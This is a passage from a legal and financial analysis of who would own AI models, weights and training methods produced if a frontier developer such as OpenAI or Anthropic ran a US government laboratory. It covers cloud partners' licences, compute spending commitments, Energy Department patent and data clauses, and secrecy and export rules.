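Amazon's rights could also depend on the terms of the laboratory contract. Financing agreements often treat an exclusive licence of nearly all of a company's technology as a sale of the company. Such a clause would probably not apply if the government asked for exclusive rights to a model built in the laboratory, but if it asked for exclusive rights to Claude itself, Amazon might be able to demand repayment or conversion of its notes. An agency that wanted to avoid a dispute with Anthropic's investors would therefore have reason to limit its demands to the laboratory's own work.

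Information rights usually cover accounts and budgets, and seldom technical secrets. An investor might be entitled to learn that Anthropic had signed a large government contract. Now that Anthropic is a public company, other shareholders might be too, but none of them would learn how to build the model.

### What the clouds may do with Claude

Customers can buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026) quotes the prospectus on an arrangement in which Anthropic contracts directly with each customer and pays the cloud company a fee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

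A company can sell access to a model without any right to use the weights for its own purposes. But the weights have to be on the machines that answer customers' requests, and many of those machines belong to the cloud companies. Anthropic reported using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and it also runs Claude on Google's TPU chips. Copies of Claude's weights must therefore be in both companies' data centres.

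Anthropic may not have day-to-day control of all those copies. Amazon's technical documentation for Bedrock has described how Amazon copies model suppliers' software into accounts that the suppliers cannot access. This protects customers, because suppliers cannot read their requests, but it also means that Amazon does more than provide data center space.

Amazon's rights are still much narrower than those Microsoft has under its licence. A host may run the weights for purposes their owner has agreed to, which here means answering paying customers' requests. Nothing public indicates that Amazon or Google may use Claude's weights for their own products, or Anthropic's methods to develop their own models. Zinner notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products, and companies that already had Microsoft's kind of licence would have less need to buy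 them.

Anthropic also had good reason to disclose such a licence if one existed. Amazon and Google both sell models that compete with Claude, so a duty to give either of them Claude's weights for its own use would be among the most important facts for anyone buying Anthropic's shares. Leaving it out of the prospectus would expose the company to lawsuits.

Narrower rights could more easily have escaped notice. A resale contract might let Amazon keep serving existing customers for some months after Anthropic withdrew a model, which would be awkward if officials wanted it withdrawn for safety reasons. Anthropic might also have promised each cloud company every new model as it came out. A promise of every model that Anthropic "makes generally available" would not cover one that never left a government laboratory, but a promise of "every Claude model" might.

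Without such a promise, a laboratory's model would reach a cloud company only if Anthropic decided to sell or run it there. But if the operator brought an existing version of Claude to the laboratory as a starting point, Amazon and Google would probably already be hosting that version's weights.

### What the competition authorities found

Two competition authorities have examined these partnerships with access to unpublished documents. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small. The decision was based on size, so it is not evidence about how much influence Amazon had.

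Two months later, the authority made a more useful decision on Google, concluding that the company had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises. This is consistent with the American court filings on Google's lack of votes and board seats.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. They also warned that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. These general findings also cover OpenAI, so they may not all apply to Anthropic.

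The warning about technical information is plausible for Amazon and Google because both design chips that Anthropic trains on. Engineers who help a customer run very large training jobs will learn something about how the customer works. This gives them much less access than the research rights Microsoft obtained from OpenAI, but a laboratory that used Trainium chips or TPUs might want to decide whose engineers could come in to fix them.

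All of these findings are old by the industry's standards. Google had invested a little over $3 billion in Anthropic by early 2025, and it invested about $20 billion more in 2026 alone. Anthropic has also since signed the spending commitments that now tie it most firmly to the cloud companies, and a supplier can have influence without any votes.

### The minimum spending commitments

Anthropic has committed to spend a minimum amount with each of three cloud companies, whether or not it uses the capacity. In the October filing, the minimums were $110.0 billion for Amazon through April 2036, about $114.5 billion for Google through July 2033 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft through May 2033. The amendment of 2 November raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft's minimum in the final prospectus is $47.2 billion through June 2033.

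| Cloud company | Minimum in October | Latest minimum | Latest period | Simple yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7.1 billion |
| Total | $269.4 billion | $278.5 billion | | $34.6 billion |

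If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also cancel capacity blocks that Microsoft has not delivered. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) confirms that the amendment of 10 November kept these terms. If Anthropic decided to work for the government, that would not be a breach by Amazon, so Anthropic would have to keep paying unless the law excused it.

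These minimums are less than a third of Anthropic's total obligations, which *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts at $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion it also expects to pay for more TPU capacity from Google and others between 2028 and 2031.

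Some of the other contracts are easier to cancel. Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, but Zinner reports that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the fixed periods end in January and March 2027.

### If Anthropic moved its training to a government site

If Anthropic began operating a government laboratory and did all its training there, on government machines, while still serving its customers from the clouds, it would spend less with the cloud companies and might have to make shortfall payments.

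In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue on compute and infrastructure. That is about $9.0 billion, or $17.9 billion a year. Sean gives $9.86 billion for the third quarter alone, which is a yearly rate of $39.4 billion. The published figures do not divide this between training and serving, so the example below tries two splits. It rests on some simple assumptions:

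- The minimums fall evenly across each contract's term, and the cloud companies check them every year.
- All of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft and counts towards the minimums.
- Extra spending with one of them makes up for a shortfall with another.
- Anthropic finds no other use for the capacity that training used to occupy.

The shortfall is then $34.6 billion minus whatever Anthropic still spends on serving customers.

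| Yearly spending before the move | Shortfall if no training moves | Shortfall if training was a quarter of spending | Shortfall if training was half of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17.9 billion (rate in the first half of 2026) | $17 billion | $21 billion | $26 billion |
| $39.4 billion (rate in the third quarter) | None | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| $70 billion | None | None | None |

In the first row, Anthropic falls short even if it moves nothing. This is mostly due to timing, since the Google and Amazon commitments began in April and May, and Microsoft's only in November. Anthropic is unlikely to have agreed to minimums it was certain to miss in the first year, so the real minimums probably start low and rise, or the cloud companies add up the spending over a longer period.

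The third-quarter row better reflects current spending. At that rate, Anthropic spends about $5 billion a year more than the combined minimums, so it could move only about an eighth of its spending elsewhere before falling below them. If training were half of the total and Anthropic moved all of it, the shortfall would be about $15 billion a year, roughly 300 times the fee Triad earned for running Los Alamos in fiscal 2024.

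But Anthropic's compute costs rose about 77 percent between the second and third quarters, and one more quarter like that would bring the yearly rate to $70 billion. Spending on serving customers would then meet the minimums by itself, even if training had been half of the total, because under these assumptions there is no shortfall once serving costs $34.6 billion a year.

Two of the assumptions may make the shortfall look smaller than it is. Some of Anthropic's spending goes to other suppliers, and the SpaceXAI contracts alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. The minimums are also in separate contracts, so heavy spending at Google would probably not count toward Amazon's minimum. In its May 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) called AWS its main cloud provider and training partner, so Amazon might lose the most business if training moved.

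The other two probably make it look larger. Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool, so it could use the capacity no longer used for training to serve more customers. It could also cancel the SpaceXAI capacity in 2027 and move that work to the three clouds, where the spending would count towards the minimums.

It also matters when Amazon checks Anthropic's spending. If Amazon adds it up only at the end of the contract, a few years of low spending would cost Anthropic nothing at the time. Anthropic could spend $5 billion a year with Amazon for three years, then $13.6 billion a year for the remaining seven, and still reach $110 billion.

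A shortfall seems avoidable if demand for Claude keeps growing, but likely if it stalls. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments are fixed. Moving training to a government laboratory would add to that risk, because that training could no longer use the capacity that customers had left idle.

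Anthropic could try to satisfy the minimums by buying the laboratory's computing from Amazon or Google and charging it to the government as a cost of the work. That spending would have a fair chance of counting toward them. But the laboratory's models would run on a cloud partner's machines, and the government would not own the laboratory's most important equipment.

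## Who owns what a contractor makes in a government laboratory, and what a partner's licence would reach

A developer can license only what it owns or has permission to license. If OpenAI trained a model in a government laboratory and the government owned the result, Microsoft's licence from OpenAI would give Microsoft no right to use that model, however broadly the licence was worded. Microsoft's complaint would be against OpenAI, and the government could keep the model.

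The second premise of the obstacle argument, that a partner's right covers work done in the laboratory, therefore depends on who gets title to contract work and on what the developer may do with work it does not own. Commercial licences often cover whatever the licensor "owns or controls", and a company controls something in this sense if it can pass it on without breaking a contract or a law. If the government held title to the laboratory's model but allowed the developer to use and share it, the developer could still have to provide it to a partner.

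### The rules in force in December 2026

The government has been rewriting its purchasing regulations since 2025. In September 2025, the council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation posted a new Part 27, which covers patents, data and copyrights (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-26 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 27* (2026) has required the department's contracting offices to follow the new text since January 2026. According to GSA, which buys goods and services for much of the government, the rewrite removed several clauses, including one on commercial software licences.

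Military contracts follow the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 27*, which stays in effect until the department withdraws it or moves it into the permanent regulations. Officials planned to propose permanent rules during 2026, according to *U.S. Department of War Memo*, a summary by the consultancy HKA.

The most important clauses for a laboratory operator are in DEAR, the Energy Department's supplement to the general regulation, and date from December 2024. The department has begun to revise DEAR too, starting with parts such as the one on negotiated contracts, which its *PF 2026-57 Class Deviation to DEAR Part 915* (2026) updated in June. The department does not appear to have replaced the laboratory clauses, so a contract signed now would probably start from the 2024 text.

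### Title to inventions

Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a chapter of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, a nonprofit organisation or small business can keep title to an invention it makes with federal money. To do so, it must disclose the invention to the agency, decide within two years whether to keep title, and apply for a patent. The government gets a permanent free licence.

An agency can withhold this choice in a few situations, including in contracts to operate Energy Department facilities that work mainly on nuclear weapons or naval reactors. That exception covers only inventions from those two programmes, so a nonprofit that ran Los Alamos could still expect to keep title to a training method from unrelated AI research there.

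None of this helps OpenAI's commercial arm or Anthropic, since both are large for-profit companies. Most agencies let large companies keep their inventions anyway, under a 1983 presidential memorandum that the general patent rules in *Subpart 27.3* cite alongside the Act. The Energy Department cannot simply do the same, because two older statutes give the government title to inventions made under the department's contracts.

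The narrower statute is the U.S. Code's *§ 2182. Inventions conceived during Commission contracts; ownership; waiver; hearings*, which covers inventions useful for producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy. A general method for training language models would not usually qualify, though a method for simulating warheads might. Section 5908 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* covers most of the department's other research. If someone whose job is research makes an invention related to that research, the United States takes title, even if the idea came outside working hours. The section also covers unpatented discoveries, which matters because AI developers keep most of their methods secret and some of those methods may be too abstract to patent.

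The standard clause for a for-profit operator, *970.5227-11 Patent rights* (2024), is narrower than section 5908 because it covers only inventions that are or may be patentable. The operator agrees to assign to the government any such invention that it conceives, or first makes work in practice, under the contract. If OpenAI's researchers thought of a training method in San Francisco but first got it to work on the laboratory's machines, the government would own the method. A careful developer would therefore test its promising ideas on its own machines first.

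The clause contains only a promise to assign, which can fail. In Stanford v. Roche, a researcher had agreed to assign future inventions to Stanford, then signed a company's form that immediately assigned them to the company, and the company's form prevailed. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Bayh-Dole Act did not automatically give Stanford title. A cloud partner with equally strong wording could in theory acquire title to an invention before the government did. But Microsoft has announced a licence, not an assignment, and the two Energy Department statutes vest title directly in the government, as the Court noted.

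### Waivers and licences back to the operator

The department can waive its title, and a developer would have a reasonable case for a waiver. Section 5908 lists eleven considerations for a waiver at the time of contracting. They include whether the department needs to offer one to secure the contractor's participation, and how far the contractor developed the field at its own expense. Both favour a frontier developer, though another consideration, the likely effect on competition and market concentration, probably doesn't.

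According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, a large company with such a waiver gets a different clause, *970.5227-12 Patent rights* (2024), unless the waiver's terms replace it. The operator can then keep title, and the government gets a free, non-exclusive licence. The operator cannot keep title to classified national security technology without a specific grant. The clause's list of excepted fields includes quantum information science but not artificial intelligence, though the department can add fields without the operator's consent. A separate U.S. Code provision, *§ 7261a. Protection of sensitive technical information*, covers requests to waive title to inventions from nuclear weapons work.

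A waiver would help Microsoft considerably because OpenAI would own the invention and could license it. Microsoft's research rights, if they survive, might cover the invention without further negotiation.

Microsoft might also obtain rights without a waiver. The operator can ask for a free, revocable licence to patents that the government obtains on the operator's inventions. If the department agrees, the licence extends to American subsidiaries and affiliates within the operator's corporate structure. It also lets the operator grant sublicences, to the extent that it "was legally obligated to do so at the time the contract was awarded".

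That wording fits Microsoft closely. Microsoft holds only a minority stake in OpenAI, so it is probably not an affiliate in this sense, but OpenAI already owes it a licence. If OpenAI signed a laboratory contract in 2027 and obtained this licence, it could probably pass the patent rights on to Microsoft, provided its existing promise covers such inventions. A partner that struck its deal after the award could not use the provision. The department has complete discretion to refuse OpenAI's request.

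Under both patent clauses, the operator also grants the government a free licence to use, at the facility, any invention used in running it, including inventions that predate the contract. A replacement operator could therefore keep using OpenAI's patented methods there. The licence is much less useful for secret methods, because it does not oblige anyone to explain them. If Microsoft's research rights are still exclusive, OpenAI might need Microsoft's consent before granting this licence.

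### Title to data and software

The data clauses cover most of what a frontier developer produces, including weights, code, training logs and datasets, because these are not inventions in the patent sense. Laboratories with a mission to transfer technology to industry use *970.5227-2 Rights in data-technology transfer* (2024). Under *970.2704-3 Contract clauses*, other management and operating contracts use *970.5227-1 Rights in data-facilities* (2024). Under both data clauses, the government owns any technical data and software that the operator first produces in carrying out the contract, unless the department's patent counsel directs otherwise in writing. Officials can inspect this material at any reasonable time and order its delivery, and the operator must leave a copy at the facility.

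For material that the operator brings with it, the government gets rights of use. These come in three grades:

- With unlimited rights, the government can use, copy, adapt and publish the material for any purpose, and let others do so.
- Limited rights apply to confidential data, other than software, that the operator developed at private expense. The government can copy the data and use it internally, but cannot manufacture with it. It can disclose the data outside the government only to certain recipients, such as evaluators and other contractors in the same programme, most of whom must keep it confidential.
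- Restricted rights apply to software that the operator developed at private expense and that is secret, commercially confidential or published under copyright. The government can run it on the computers for which it acquired it and on their replacements, keep backups, modify it, and share it with service contractors under the same restrictions.

The operator has to claim these protections by identifying confidential material when it first delivers it. Otherwise, the government's licence comes without the limits in the standard notices. The government is also presumed to have unlimited rights in software delivered with an ordinary copyright notice but no statement reserving unpublished rights.

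Outside the Energy Department's laboratories, the government usually gets broad rights in new data without owning it. The general clause, as it stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), gave the government unlimited rights in data first produced under the contract and left the contractor as owner. Section *27.404-1 Unlimited rights data* makes an exception for minor modifications to private data or software. Defense clauses have traditionally based the government's rights on who paid for the development, giving it unlimited rights where it paid for all of it.

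Unlimited rights would let the government do almost anything with a model, but would not stop the developer from doing the same or licensing the model to a partner. This could be the arrangement at the research centre that the Federation of American Scientists proposed under the Department of Commerce, unless the centre's contract used the Energy Department's terms.

The same could happen inside an Energy Department laboratory if the developer worked there as a subcontractor. If OpenAI trained models at Los Alamos for Triad, the current operator, the subcontract would normally include a version of the general data clause. The government-ownership clause would apply instead if the work involved designing or operating the facility or its special equipment.

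| Role of a large for-profit developer | Title to its inventions | Title to new data and software |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of an Energy Department laboratory | Government, unless waived | Government |
| Subcontractor in such a laboratory | Government, unless waived | Usually the developer |
| Contractor to most other agencies | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |

### What the operator may do with data it does not own

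Even when the government owns the data, both laboratory data clauses let the operator use data that it first produces "for its private purposes", once it has met its delivery obligations and subject to the contract's security and patent terms. In an unclassified laboratory, OpenAI could apparently train a model at public expense, give the government one copy and keep another for its own use.

It is less clear whether OpenAI could then give the weights to Microsoft. A company's private purposes could include keeping its promises to business partners, and a developer uses a model largely by selling access to it. But the patent clause, unlike the data clauses, mentions sublicences to existing partners, which suggests the department did not intend the same result for data.

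The technology transfer clause also has a separate procedure for commercial licensing. The operator asks the department for permission to assert copyright and states that it plans to commercialise the work, normally within five years. Once it has permission, it can license the work to others. The department must refuse if release would harm national security or American industrial competitiveness. Until the department grants permission, the suggested notice for software authorises use only for governmental purposes and forbids public release.

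The better reading is therefore that the developer can use the model in its own business but needs the department's approval before licensing the weights to a partner. Some cases would fall awkwardly between the two, such as OpenAI running the model for its own customers on Microsoft's machines.

The technology transfer clause makes it easier to release software as open source. The operator notifies the programme that funded the software, and if officials neither consent nor object within two weeks, the operator may assert copyright for the release. This default is sensible for a physics code but strange for the training code of a frontier model. Both data clauses require the operator to make scientific and technical information broadly available through a central department office. The department designed these terms to spread the results of research, so an agency that wanted exclusive public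 control would have to change them.

### Whether model weights count as software

The definitions in the data clauses do not mention model weights, and no court or agency appears to have settled how to classify them. Weights are certainly "data", which means recorded information in any form, but it is unclear whether they are technical data or computer software.

Software includes programs, which are instructions that cause a computer to perform an operation, and the algorithms, formulae and design details from which someone could produce a program. It does not include databases, which are collections of data for a computer to store, process and operate on. Scientific or technical data in a database counts as technical data.

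Weights are arguably software because they determine what a model can do. Two models with the same architecture and inference code can have very different abilities because their weights differ. One could also regard a model as a formula with the weights as its coefficients, and the definition of software includes formulae.

A computer executes the inference code, which reads the weights as numbers to multiply and add, much as a weather program reads temperatures. Weights therefore fit the definition of a database very well, so technical data seems the better classification for them, while inference code and training code are plainly software. A developer could reasonably argue that weights are software too, so the two sides would do well to write a definition into the contract.

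For a model first produced under the contract, it hardly matters whether the weights are classified as software or technical data, because the government owns new work of both kinds. The classification matters more for weights that the operator already had. If they are software, the government has an express right to modify them but can use them only on particular computers. If they are technical data, the government can use them on any of its machines and share them with other contractors in the same programme, but the standard notice contains no express right to modify them. A government that wanted to finetune OpenAI's existing model on its own might therefore prefer the software classification.

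### What the partner's contract would have to cover

Microsoft can claim something made in the laboratory only if its own contract also covers it. Similar claims by Amazon or Google would depend on whether the company holds a promise covering every Claude model, and no such promise is public.

Microsoft's licence runs through 2032, and the October 2025 terms expressly included models that did not yet exist. It is unclear from the announcements whether the licence covers everything OpenAI trains or only what OpenAI owns. An ordinary licence would not cover a model that a customer owned from the start, but OpenAI might separately have promised not to take on work that left Microsoft with no rights to the result. Breaking that promise would give Microsoft a claim against OpenAI for damages.

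When a private operator's employees write software, the operator normally owns the copyright at first, and the department can direct it to assign that copyright to the government. Under American copyright law, a written non-exclusive licence generally survives a later transfer of the copyright. If Microsoft's licence already covers OpenAI's future code, Microsoft could argue that the government's copyright is subject to that licence. The argument has limited practical value because the licence would protect Microsoft from an infringement claim without obliging the government to hand over a copy. It would also do little for weights, which copyright may not protect at all.

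OpenAI could also operate the laboratory through a subsidiary, as Honeywell does at Sandia. Technology licences commonly cover the property of the licensor's affiliates, often defined as companies under common control, so that the licensor cannot avoid its obligations by moving work to a new company. The announcements do not define affiliates, but the contract probably does, because OpenAI already had both a nonprofit and a commercial arm when it first signed with Microsoft.

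A wholly owned subsidiary would therefore probably not fall outside the licence. A joint company one-third owned by OpenAI might, because OpenAI would not control it. Triad, which has three members, is a working example of a shared operator. But the joint company would need OpenAI's existing methods and probably its staff, and OpenAI might want the improvements back in return. Once OpenAI had the right to use and license those improvements, Microsoft could claim them under a licence that covers what OpenAI controls.

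The announcements also contain nothing about property that OpenAI uses but does not own. If the licence covers only what OpenAI owns, it would not cover a government-owned model that OpenAI takes out of the laboratory for private use. If the licence covers anything OpenAI may license, whether it covers the model depends on the permission that the Energy Department gives.

### Existing weights copied into the laboratory

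Suppose OpenAI operates an Energy Department laboratory and loads one of its commercial models onto the laboratory's machines. The model is background work, so OpenAI still owns it. The government gets limited or restricted rights, depending on how one classifies the weights, and can keep using the laboratory's copy if it replaces OpenAI as operator.

Microsoft's claim to the model is as strong as before. The data clauses do not cancel a licence that OpenAI has already granted, and Microsoft may well have its own copy. But Microsoft gains no right to the copy in the laboratory, and since the April 2026 amendment it cannot object to OpenAI giving the government a licence.

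OpenAI could accidentally improve the government's position by failing to mark the weights, or the government could buy broader rights. Neither would take the model away from Microsoft. To get exclusive control of an existing model, the government would have to end Microsoft's rights and recover any copy Microsoft held.

### Existing weights further trained on classified data

If OpenAI trained the same model further on classified documents, changing all of its weights, the new weights would look like data first produced under the contract, which the government would own. But the definition of restricted software includes "minor modifications", and the general rules have a similar exception for privately developed data. If the new weights are a minor modification of the old ones, OpenAI could argue that it still owns them.

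It is hard to say which changes to a neural network are minor. Further training might change every weight by a tiny amount and use a small fraction of the original computing, yet give the model knowledge it previously lacked. The technology transfer clause gives a hint in its rules on copyright permission, where minor versions are those, such as patches and bug fixes, that have the same funding source and "substantially same functionality". A model trained at government expense to answer questions about classified weapons data has a new funding source and new functions, so by that standard the government has the better claim to the new weights.

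Owning the new weights would not necessarily remove OpenAI's rights in the old ones. The restricted rights notice allows the government to combine private software with its own, but the private portions stay restricted. In a fully retrained model, each weight is the old number plus a change, so no portion is purely private or purely the government's. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones would still separate the two. The file of changes would belong to the government and the original file to OpenAI, and reproducing the new model would require both.

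Some training methods keep the original weights separate from the newly trained ones from the start. For example, a layer's weights might form a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, or about 67 million. A method called low-rank adaptation leaves this grid unchanged during training. It trains two thin grids instead, for example 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, and adds their product to the original. The thin grids contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the original count. The government could own the thin grids outright while OpenAI kept the original, with little room for dispute.

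Microsoft's claim to the new weights is weak if the government owns them and much stronger if they count as a minor modification of an OpenAI model. Even then, secrecy law would probably prevent OpenAI from delivering them. Microsoft keeps its rights to the original model in both cases. The best way to make the result predictable would be an explicit contract term on models derived from background work.

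### A new model trained from scratch with the company's methods

The government's claim is strongest if OpenAI trains a new model from randomly initialised weights on government machines. The weights are then first produced under the contract, so the government owns them whether they count as technical data or software. It also owns the new code and the training logs. This is true even if OpenAI uses its own methods.

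The methods remain OpenAI's. The government has limited or restricted rights in whatever private code and documents OpenAI used, and a facilities licence for any patented methods. If the government changed operators, the new operator would have the model and the records of how OpenAI trained it, but could use OpenAI's private material only under those restrictions. The new operator would also lack any knowledge that OpenAI's staff had not written down.

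As long as the government owns the model and the model stays in the laboratory, Microsoft probably has no right to use it. The earlier question of whether an internal model falls under research rights or model rights would then matter only if OpenAI had some right to license the model.

OpenAI could acquire such a right in several ways. The department's patent counsel might let it keep title or license the work commercially. OpenAI might also do the work as a subcontractor or for another agency, and own the model under the general rules. In any of these arrangements, Microsoft's licence would probably reach the model unless secrecy rules or new contract terms prevented it. If OpenAI took a copy out of the laboratory for its private purposes and released it as a product, Microsoft would have a strong practical argument that it was now like any other OpenAI model, whatever the exact limits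 of the private-use right.

### A method invented in the laboratory and carried back by staff

Suppose, finally, that a researcher at the laboratory discovers a better way to train models and later returns to OpenAI's headquarters. If the method may be patentable, OpenAI must report it to the department, and the government gets title. If it is not patentable, section 5908 may still give the government title, since it covers unpatented discoveries. The government also owns the notebooks, code and experimental results in which the researcher recorded the method.

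The government would find it difficult to use this title to control the method. The clauses define data as recorded information, which excludes what the researcher remembers. Without a patent, the government could stop OpenAI from using the method only through secrecy rules, a confidentiality term or some claim based on section 5908, and it would first have to learn that OpenAI was using it. The private-use right may let OpenAI use even the written results. If the government did get a patent, OpenAI could ask for a licence that included the right to sublicense to Microsoft.

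This case therefore gives Microsoft its best chance of gaining rights to contract work. The laboratory's method would fall under Microsoft's research rights once OpenAI started using it, and OpenAI's staff might not remember where the idea came from. Those rights probably end by 2030, but a good training method could be worth a great deal in three years.

Where and when the method was invented would matter a good deal in a dispute. If OpenAI conceived the method and made it work before the contract began, it is background work and OpenAI owns it. If the researcher conceived it at the laboratory, or first made it work there, the government has the better claim. The two sides could easily disagree about whether a method that had slightly improved one small test model already "worked". This is partly why the patent clause requires laboratory notebooks or equivalent records. A developer whose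 researchers alternated weeks between the laboratory and headquarters would need unusually good records.

The table assumes that OpenAI operates an Energy Department laboratory under the standard clauses with no waiver, and leaves secrecy rules aside.

| Case | Likely owner | Government's rights | Microsoft's claim | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing weights copied into the laboratory | OpenAI | Limited or restricted rights in its copy | Strong, through its existing licence, but not to the laboratory's copy | An agreement to end Microsoft's licence |
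| Existing weights further trained on classified data | Probably the government for the new weights, OpenAI for the original | Ownership of the changes, narrower rights in the original | Strong for the original, weak for the new weights | A finding that the further training was a minor modification |
| New model trained from scratch | Government | Ownership of the model, narrower rights in OpenAI's private methods | Weak while the model stays in the laboratory | Permission for OpenAI to own or license the model, or work as a subcontractor |
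| Method invented in the laboratory and carried back | Government, at least if the method is patentable | Title and ownership of the records, but little control over what staff remember | Fairly strong once OpenAI uses the method, if research rights survive | Proof that the method already worked before the contract, or a confidentiality term that binds the staff |

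## Secrecy rules that stop a licence from being performed

Microsoft could hold a valid licence to a laboratory's model and never receive the model if the law forbade OpenAI to hand it over. American courts do not order a company to break the law, and they generally excuse a party from performing a contract while a government order makes performance unlawful. If the order is temporary, the duty to perform usually resumes when the order ends.

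The excuse is weaker for a company that foresaw the obstacle. If OpenAI took on secret work knowing that Microsoft's licence might cover the results, Microsoft could argue that OpenAI had accepted the risk and owed it damages. The laboratory would keep its model either way, and the dispute between the two companies would be about money.

### Classification by executive order

Officials classify most government secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. They can classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government. The information must also fall within a listed category, such as weapons systems, intelligence or scientific matters related to national security. An authorised official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

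Because of the first requirement, officials could classify a model that the government paid OpenAI to train, but not the commercial model that OpenAI brought to the project, however dangerous they thought it was. If OpenAI trained that commercial model further on secret documents, an agency would probably give the new weights the same classification as the documents, since language models can memorise and repeat passages. The original weights would stay unclassified, including any copy that Microsoft held.

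Training methods are harder to classify. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, or classify anything to restrain competition. Keeping a training method from Microsoft would therefore not be a lawful reason to classify it. A laboratory could easily end up with a classified model and an unclassified method for building it, and Microsoft's research rights, if they survive, cover methods.

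### Restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines its own category of secrets, called restricted data. It covers data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and whether or not an official has reviewed it. In 1979 the government used the Act to get an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

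Most AI work falls outside the definition of restricted data. A faster way to train a neural network is not data about nuclear weapons, even if scientists later use the network to study them. Model weights trained on warhead test results would probably count if someone could recover those results by querying the model. Restricted data has no expiry date and stays secret until the government declassifies it.

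If a commercial model with no access to secret documents produced a correct warhead design by itself, the design could be restricted data, and someone might argue that the model's weights were too. No court appears to have considered this question. If the argument succeeded, the Act would apply to Microsoft's own copy of the model, whereas Executive Order 13526 ordinarily would not.

### Invention secrecy orders

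A patent office normally publishes the inventions it patents. But under section 181 of the patent statute, if a defence agency concludes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. This applies to private inventions as well as government ones. The order lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner can renew it if the agency still sees a need.

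The rule would rarely matter to an AI laboratory, because it takes effect only after someone applies for a patent, and developers mostly keep their methods as trade secrets. Under the mildest kind of order, which aims to prevent unlawful exports and leaves most use within the United States unrestricted, OpenAI might still be able to tell Microsoft about the invention.

Section 183 provides compensation, separately from the constitutional rule on government taking of property. Once the patent office has told an applicant that only the secrecy order is blocking a patent, the applicant can claim for the damage the order caused and for any government use of the invention. If the applicant and the agency cannot settle, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more. The right belongs to the applicant and its successors, so a company with an ordinary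 licence probably could not claim. OpenAI would often have no claim either, since the government would normally own the invention.

### Clearances and need-to-know

To hold classified material, a company needs a facility clearance, and its staff need personal ones. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a facility clearance, based on a contract that requires access, and officials then check for foreign ownership, control or influence. Personal clearances are generally open only to American citizens. This would be a serious problem for an AI laboratory, since many of the field's researchers are not citizens, and a government that classified more work than necessary would lose their help on it.

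A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets but does not entitle them to see any particular one. Under the executive order, they must also have a "need to know", meaning that they require the specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised governmental function. Selling an office assistant is not such a function, so a Microsoft engineer with the highest clearance would have no right to see a classified laboratory model merely because Microsoft had licensed it.

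### Export controls

Export controls restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad. They can also apply within the United States, because the Commerce Department treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

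Such controls would not ordinarily stop OpenAI from giving weights to American staff at a Microsoft data centre in Virginia. They could stop Microsoft from copying the weights to Ireland or letting foreign engineers work on them, which would make the licence less valuable to a company with customers around the world.

The other rules can stop a delivery inside the country, but they cover different parts of a laboratory's work:

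| Work | Classification | Restricted data | Invention secrecy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing commercial weights, as OpenAI sells them | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| The same weights further trained on warhead data | Yes | Probably | No |
| New general-purpose model trained from scratch for the government | Yes, if disclosure would harm national security | Usually not | No |
| General training method | Usually not | No | Only if someone applies for a patent |

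### The June 2026 withdrawal

The government has used export controls to stop the sale of a frontier model, and some analysts concluded from this that American developers now need permission to release one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a "de facto" licensing system. It grew out of Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, which set up a pre-release review of new models that was supposed to be voluntary.

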